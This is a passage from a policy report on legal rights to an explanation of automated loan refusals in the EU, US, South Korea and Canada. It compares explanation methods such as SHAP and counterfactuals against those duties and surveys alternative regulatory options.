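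The right also has exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, and cases where EU or national law restricts the right. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc before the Act was adopted therefore questioned what the article adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but concluded that it could still be useful. The article is most obviously useful for decisions in which a person plays a real part.

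### Which duties did the 2026 Omnibus postpone?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed Articles 13 and 14. These articles, and almost all of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the product-related systems in Annex I. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. For some product-related systems, the European Commission may also limit the duties in these sections where product law already gives equivalent protection.

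The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains Article 86 according to the European Commission's online copy of the amended text (*Article 86*). The article therefore still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) likewise describes the Annex III postponement as a delay to the requirements on high-risk systems.

On the text alone, Article 86 is already in force. But it is doubtful whether an applicant can use it yet, because the right exists only for "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A court could still apply Article 86 by treating Annex III as a sufficient list in itself, and by pointing out that legislators who named the postponed sections so precisely could have added Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it.

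The second and stronger reason is that Article 86 may not apply to systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems in service before the postponed date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. Every system that a private bank uses today entered service before December 2027, so on a literal reading Article 86 does not yet bind the bank, and may never bind it if the design stays the same. One could argue that this grace period does not limit Article 86, because the preamble describes it mainly as extra time for providers and Article 86 binds deployers. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public bodies have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

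The postponement does not affect the GDPR, so people can still use the rights confirmed in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases. Those rights could change too, because the Omnibus was part of a larger package that includes proposed amendments to the GDPR. The rest of that package was not yet law when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### A new right for borrowers

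From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive will give loan applicants in the EU a more specific right to an explanation. It applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not solely automated. Applicants can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

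For an ordinary borrower, this may matter more than Article 86. The directive requires an explanation of the assessment itself, which leaves the bank less room to say only that 40 is below 70. It applies whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act, or even counts as AI. But it does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000, and because it is a directive, applicants will rely on the national laws that implement it.

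### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

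The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if their relevance is unclear to the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

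The commentary allows a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons in more than one way. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. These two methods can give different reasons. If the bank in the loan model uses Shapley values as the points for each factor, income is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants. But the applicants who only just pass have no steady income either, so when the applicant is compared with them, income gets zero, and history and debt get 18 each.

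The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it said that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot state specific and accurate reasons. In the second, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form when it does not reflect the real one. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check whether both circulars are still in effect before relying on them. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so withdrawing guidance cannot remove it.

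### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, states as a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind its final output, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Businesses that develop "high-impact" AI, such as AI used for loan screening, or offer products or services that use it, must also, where technically feasible, have a plan for explaining its results, its main criteria and, in outline, its training data. The EU and US rules make no such allowance for technical feasibility. The South Korean government has said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

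Under Canada's Guideline E-23, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions expects the banks and insurers it supervises to manage the risks of their models from development to retirement, with closer control of riskier models. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as older statistical models. A model's explainability is one consideration in judging its risk. Banks and insurers answer to the supervisor for how they manage these risks, and the guideline gives a refused applicant no right to an explanation.

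### The duties compared

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Decisions or systems covered | Subject of the explanation | Applies from | Presupposes recoverable reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person concerned | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Procedure and output | May 2018 | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller to the person concerned | The same | None, but a right to human intervention and to contest the decision | May 2018 | No |
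| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | High-risk systems | Model and output | December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, for the benefit of human overseers | High-risk systems | Model and output | December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | Decisions based on most systems in Annex III | Procedure and main elements of the decision | August 2026 on the text, but of doubtful use before December 2027 | Partly |
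| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Procedure and output | 20 November 2026 | Yes |
| US Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Credit refusals, automated or not | Output | Already in force | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI business to the people affected | High-impact AI | Output, main criteria and training data | January 2026 | Only as far as feasible |
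| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Financial firm to supervisor | The firm's models | Model | May 2027 | No |

The three duties marked "yes" depend on the lender being able to find out why its model produced a particular score. Regulation B depends on this most directly, because a lender cannot name the principal reasons accurately without knowing them. The GDPR requires less detail about which factors mattered most, but more about how the system used the person's data. None of the three requires the lender to recover everything the model computes.

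The duties marked "partly" are more open to interpretation. A provider might satisfy much of Article 13 by reporting error rates and describing the cases in which its system is unreliable, without explaining any single output. Article 86 would require an explanation of the score only if courts decide that the main elements of a decision include the reasons for that score.

Only South Korea's law, among these, explicitly allows for cases where nobody can recover the reasons. This avoids demanding the impossible, but it could reward a lender for choosing an opaque model over one that it could have explained. Regulators could prevent this by asking what was feasible when the lender chose the model, rather than what is feasible once the model is in use.

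## Can present methods satisfy the law, and what else could regulators ask for?

Present methods can supply some of what the law requires, but none of the popular ones produces an explanation that a bank could send to an applicant as it stands. Part of the difficulty is that different fields of law call for explanations with different properties. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) found this in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, which derived requirements from data protection, fiduciary duties, product liability and other fields of European and German law. They concluded that current methods do not fully meet these requirements, especially the need for explanations to be correct and to indicate how confident a user should be in them.

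Two later studies compare particular methods with particular laws. They seem to disagree about SHAP, the most popular method.

### What legal experts thought

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR to judge explanations of a refused loan. The imaginary bank used a real model, built from many decision trees and trained on German credit data. Nine experts filled in a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers then held six follow-up interviews.

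Every expert saw a SHAP chart of how the model works in general. Each also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the applicant, a table of counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules from the LORE method. One LORE rule covers the refusal, and the other describes a similar case that the model would approve.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Clear to an average person? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
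|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one applicant | 8 | Divided | Divided | No, by a wide margin |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Divided | No or unsure | Divided |

Many of the complaints were about presentation. Experts found the charts confusing and wanted them combined with plain text, which a bank could easily provide. Other complaints were about missing content. Experts who saw LORE's rules could not tell how changes other than the suggested one would affect the decision. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards are meant to provide this information. One expert praised DiCE for showing customers how to improve their creditworthiness, but said it did not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

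The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had been right or wrong to rate the customer as high-risk. This makes sense because all these methods describe the model, and an accurate description of how it made a prediction doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

With only four to nine opinions on each method, the study can't establish which one is best. No loan applicants took part, and the experts answered before the CJEU clarified the GDPR's requirements in Dun & Bradstreet. Still, better charts and plainer text would not remove the experts' main objection that the explanations contain little to show whether a decision was lawful.

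### A compliance score

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods that work on any model. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each duty in the AI Act requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.
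2. The team rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then changed every one of them after reviewing the literature.
3. They excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation for a duty, such as a description of the whole model when the duty concerns one decision.
4. They averaged the weighted ratings for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, counting each of the three equally, to get a score between 0 and 1.

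For Article 86, the right of affected people to an explanation, faithfulness means including the inputs that influenced the output and no others. Robustness means that small changes to the input, or deliberate tampering, do not alter the explanation much. The complexity requirement is that the explanation be short. The ratings give these results for four of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Score for Article 86 |
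|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, with 0.76.

The ranking depends heavily on the ratings. DiCE got the lowest possible rating for stability because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. If its rating had been 4, the same as SHAP's, the two methods would have tied at 0.80. A bank could achieve that stability for a small model by checking every possible change, since an exhaustive search gives the same answer every time. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking, but they did not report a similar test for the ratings.

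SHAP's top rating for crediting only inputs that matter is also too high. Amoukou and Brunel found that Shapley values can give a salaried applicant points for business accounts that have no effect on any salaried applicant's score.

Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance. They also deliberately left out how an explanation is presented, and presentation was one of the experts' main complaints. This partly explains how SHAP can come first in their ranking and still disappoint lawyers. The ranking covers the information a method extracts from the model, while the lawyers were judging what a customer could do with that information.

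### What would the refusal letter say?

Suppose the bank in the loan example has to write to an applicant with steady income, missed payments and high debts. This applicant scores 64, six points short of the 70 needed. The reference applicant scores 100, and the Shapley values attribute 18 points of the 36-point gap between the two applicants to repayment history and 18 to debt. The bank lists both as reasons.

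The applicant then discovers that the missed payments belong to somebody else with the same name. According to the letter, those payments lowered the score by 18 points, so the applicant expects a corrected score of 82 and a loan. The bank corrects the record and runs the model again, but the score is still 64, because a clean history raises the score only when debt is low. The reasons in the letter were accurate, but the points attached to them misled the applicant about how much contesting the error would help.

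A better letter would read: "We refused your application because our records show both missed payments and high debts. Correcting or improving only one would not change our decision, but changing both would." This is true, and the bank can confirm it by rerunning the model. It also helps the applicant decide what to do, since disputing the missed payments is worthwhile only if they also pay off debt.

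For the original applicant, who also lacks steady income, the letter should add that income lowered the score but did not affect the decision. Otherwise, the applicant would not learn that the bank had used their income.

So the bank could write an accurate and useful letter, at least for a model this small, but it would have to use several calculations rather than copy the output of one method. A model with hundreds of inputs has far too many combinations for the bank to check them all, though it could still test each statement in the letter before sending it.

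Neither letter helps an applicant who thinks the rule itself is wrong. They might reasonably ask why high debt should cancel the benefit of a clean history, and the formula doesn't explain this. The law can provide a standard for challenging the rule. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant refused because of a postcode would have good grounds to object. A faithful explanation is therefore especially valuable when the model does something it should not, which is also when the bank has the strongest motive to avoid giving one.

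### When the explainer has something to hide

An influential objection to post-hoc explanation is based on this conflict of interest. In a 2022 paper, Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued that most situations in which the law requires an explanation are adversarial. A developer debugging a model wants the truth about it, but a bank explaining a refusal may want to avoid a complaint. Because several explanations of the same decision are usually defensible, the bank can pick the one that suits it. Bordt and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims in such cases.

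In the loan example, changing the comparison group can turn income from the main reason for the original applicant's refusal into no reason at all. The bank could choose whichever group suited it without lying, and no one could tell from the resulting numbers why it had chosen that group.

In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that someone could also deliberately build a model that discriminates by race or sex while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless inputs. A company's harmless-looking attributions for its own model are therefore weak evidence that the model does not discriminate.

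The legal experts were less worried. In the questionnaire, they identified no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers, although opinions in the interviews were more mixed. But State and colleagues had assumed that the imaginary bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully, which removed much of the reason for concern.

Bordt and colleagues' objection is stronger against attributions than against statements that can be plainly true or false, such as counterfactuals. Anyone with access to the bank's model can check that a clean history and low debt would have led to approval. The bank could still choose which of several true counterfactuals to mention, and the applicant usually has no access to the model. A regulator might have access, but could then test the model directly and would have less need for the bank's explanation.

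*Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators accredit independent firms to produce explanations, so that the bank no longer chooses how its model is explained. These firms would examine the model securely, to protect trade secrets, and write two kinds of report. Reports for consumers would give the main factors in their own case, realistic changes that would alter the outcome, and a clear statement of the explanation's limits. Reports for supervisors would cover the whole model, including how stable its explanations are and how it treats different groups.

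Such firms would have their own conflicts of interest if lenders paid them. Bauer and colleagues would therefore forbid a firm from both advising a lender on a model and certifying explanations of it, and would closely watch any firm that depends on a few large clients. They also identify a legal obstacle, which is that many explanation methods need other people's data to compare with an applicant's, and it is unclear when data protection law allows lenders to reuse old records for this.

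Their paper proposes a policy and reports no trial of it. Independence alone would not settle which of several defensible answers to give, because even an honest firm would still have to choose a comparison group. The proposal depends on regulators setting a common standard for these choices.

### Explanation or justification?

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) makes a more fundamental criticism of the duties. It argues that a legal explanation requires both intelligible causes and a justification by some norm, and that most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully offer either. Even a counterfactual does not establish that a decision based on a statistical inference is legitimate. The paper accepts that explanations can help auditors, but not that they are a sufficient legal basis for holding algorithms accountable.

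The part about causes goes too far. A bank can change an input to its own model and observe the effect, so it can make true causal statements about its decisions. The part about justification is right. The loan formula gives 36 points to people with a clean history and low debt, but studying the formula will not show that they deserve them or that using the information is lawful.

Górski makes a similar argument but reaches a more constructive conclusion. He borrows the philosophy of science's distinction between the *context of discovery*, how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, the reasons that support it. XAI methods belong to the context of discovery because they describe how a model reached its output, and they mainly serve developers. In earlier research by Górski and a colleague, lawyers who saw such explanations were unsure what to make of them. They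 were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but were shown passages of text with the most relevant words highlighted by the software.

He therefore wants the right to an explanation to include a right to a justification. A bank that refused a loan would state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argue that these justify the refusal. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

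Defenders of the existing duties can reply that the law requires adequate reasons and has never required a full account of the computation. Górski's own comparison with judges supports them. We expect a judge to give reasons that a higher court can examine, not to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered while they considered the case. The CJEU likewise held that providing a complex formula does not satisfy the GDPR, and the American rules require only the specific main reasons. On this reading, the duties don't require anything that machine learning makes impossible in principle.

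The reply works for the loan model only if the reasons given are the ones that led to the decision. A justification written afterwards may have nothing to do with them. If a postcode led to the refusal, an employee could still write a persuasive letter citing low income, a lawful reason, but the letter would not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain what the bank "actually applied".

Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with logical rules to guard against false statements. This would make the problem worse unless someone checked the text against the scoring model, because a language model can easily write fluent reasons for almost any decision. A justification should add to a faithful explanation rather than replace it.

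An auditor can test stated reasons by checking whether other applicants they apply to were also refused. If the bank in the loan example says it refused someone for lack of steady income, the auditor will find people without steady income who scored 76 and got a loan, so that reason cannot fully explain the refusal. If the bank instead cites missed payments and high debts together, the auditor will find that nobody with both was approved. This test needs only the bank's records, but it is harder when few applicants are alike.

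### What else could regulators ask for?

Regulators can require more than explanations of existing models, and their main options have different gaps.

| Option | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | A simple model that predicts well enough | Whether the rule is fair, and which reasons to give one person |
| Counterfactual disclosure | Changes that people can make, and a bank that stands by its advice | Faults in the rule itself |
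| Outcome testing and audit | Access to the model, and data on groups and repayment | The reasons for one refusal |
| Human review with stated reasons | Reviewers with time, authority and information beyond the score | Patterns that appear only across many cases |
| Rules that name a purpose, an audience and a test | Agreement on what each explanation is for | Needs that the rules did not anticipate |

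In a well-known 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argues that a model people can read needs no separate explanation, which might be inaccurate. She also holds that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit records, careful developers can usually find an interpretable model that predicts about as well as a black box. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how well the interpretable alternatives performed.

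The evidence on tabular data is fairly favourable to Rudin. In a 2018 competition on explaining credit models, run by the scoring company FICO, a team that included her submitted an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box it could train. More recently, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven common machine-learning methods with seven kinds of model that add up a separate curve for each input. Across twenty datasets, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Neither result covers models that read documents or free text, where much of the recent progress in AI has been made.

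Simplifying a formula can still change who gets a loan. If the bank replaced its formula with the best additive one, which is off by 9 points on every score, three of the eight kinds of applicant would get a different decision at the same threshold. People with a clean history and low debt but no steady income would no longer get loans, while people with steady income and only one of the other two conditions would now get them. Adding back one term for applicants with both a clean history and low debt would remove the error. Regulators should therefore not take "interpretable" to mean "additive".

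This dispute about which reasons to list arose from the loan formula, even though the formula is an interpretable model. With an interpretable model, the bank can know exactly what it computed, but it still has to decide which parts to tell an applicant.

Not all financial supervisors want to restrict black boxes. In a 2025 paper on AI explainability, the Financial Stability Institute, which supports banking and insurance supervisors worldwide, suggested that supervisors could accept less explainable models that perform better, provided that firms assess and manage the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it suggested restricting their use to certain kinds of exposure or setting a floor for the capital requirement they produce. Such a floor protects depositors even if nobody understands the model, but it does not help a refused applicant because it does not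 address the individual decision.

Bauer and colleagues warn that unclear disclosure duties may also lead lenders to simplify their models and lend to fewer people with unusual records. Whether that happens depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose, and evidence from tabular data suggests the loss may often be small.

A regulator could require counterfactual disclosure, in which lenders tell each refused applicant at least one realistic set of changes that would lead to approval. This needs no access to the formula and reveals few trade secrets. But the applicant's circumstances and the model may both change before the applicant reapplies. To address this, the regulator could make the lender honour its advice for, say, a year, as long as other facts specified in the lender's letter stay the same.

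Banks would then have a reason to suggest only changes that make repayment more likely. If closing an unused credit card raises the score without making anyone more likely to repay, people will close their cards and the score will predict less well. But a counterfactual shows only what would change the decision under the existing rule, so an applicant whose postcode lowered their score might learn only how much more they would have to earn to make up for it.

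**Outcome testing and audit.** Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, and the bank approves the applicants who have both a clean history and low debt, 400 from the first district and 200 from the second. Its formula doesn't include the district, and every refusal letter could be accurate, yet applicants from the first district are twice as likely to get a loan. Someone would have to compare approval rates between the districts to notice this.

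The difference does not by itself prove discrimination. The auditor would also have to check whether the two conditions predict repayment equally well in both districts, and the bank has no repayment records for people it refused. It could collect some by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting the losses. To test for differences by race or religion, the auditor needs data that European law restricts for good reasons. These measurement problems are serious, but solving them would answer a question about fairness that no explanation of a single decision can answer.

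Regulators could ask for human review with stated reasons. A reviewer can consider facts that the model never receives, such as a letter from a hospital explaining missed payments. But the reviewer may simply approve the computer's output. Górski cites Dutch childcare benefit cases in which automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families and the authorities relied on results that nobody could examine further. He also cites an American case in which the courts accepted a secret risk score because the decision had a separate rationale. That rationale is reassuring only if it would have led to the same decision without the score.

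Experiments with AI advice also give little reason to expect reviewers to catch a model's mistakes unaided. A regulator could check whether review works by slipping test applications with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is less informative, since a low share could mean that the model is good or that nobody is really reviewing its decisions.

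**Rules that name a purpose, an audience and a test.** Words such as "meaningful" and "clear" leave each bank to decide what an explanation is for. More specific rules could look like this:

- *To help an applicant correct errors*, the bank lists the recorded facts that it used and states whether correcting each one, or several together, would change the decision. An inspector tests this by running the model on corrected records.
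- *To help an applicant succeed next time*, the bank gives a realistic set of changes and the conditions under which its advice holds. The inspector follows people who took the advice and counts how many got a loan.
- *To help a supervisor find discrimination*, the bank reports approval and repayment rates for different groups. An independent auditor repeats the calculation on new applications.
- *To help a court judge whether a rule is lawful*, the bank supplies evidence that each factor predicts repayment and a legal argument for using it. The other side can challenge both.

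These rules would use existing methods only where those methods fit. Counterfactuals serve the second purpose well but hardly help with the fourth. Attributions could help an inspector decide what to examine in a large model, but a bank could not meet the first rule just by sending its customers a SHAP chart.

Rules like these would be longer than the current laws, and regulators would need staff who can run models. Regulators would also have to make some of the technical choices that banks now make. If a rule requires a bank to give the "main reasons" for a refusal, it should specify whom the bank must compare the applicant with. Otherwise two banks with the same model could refuse the same person, give different main reasons, and both comply with the rule.
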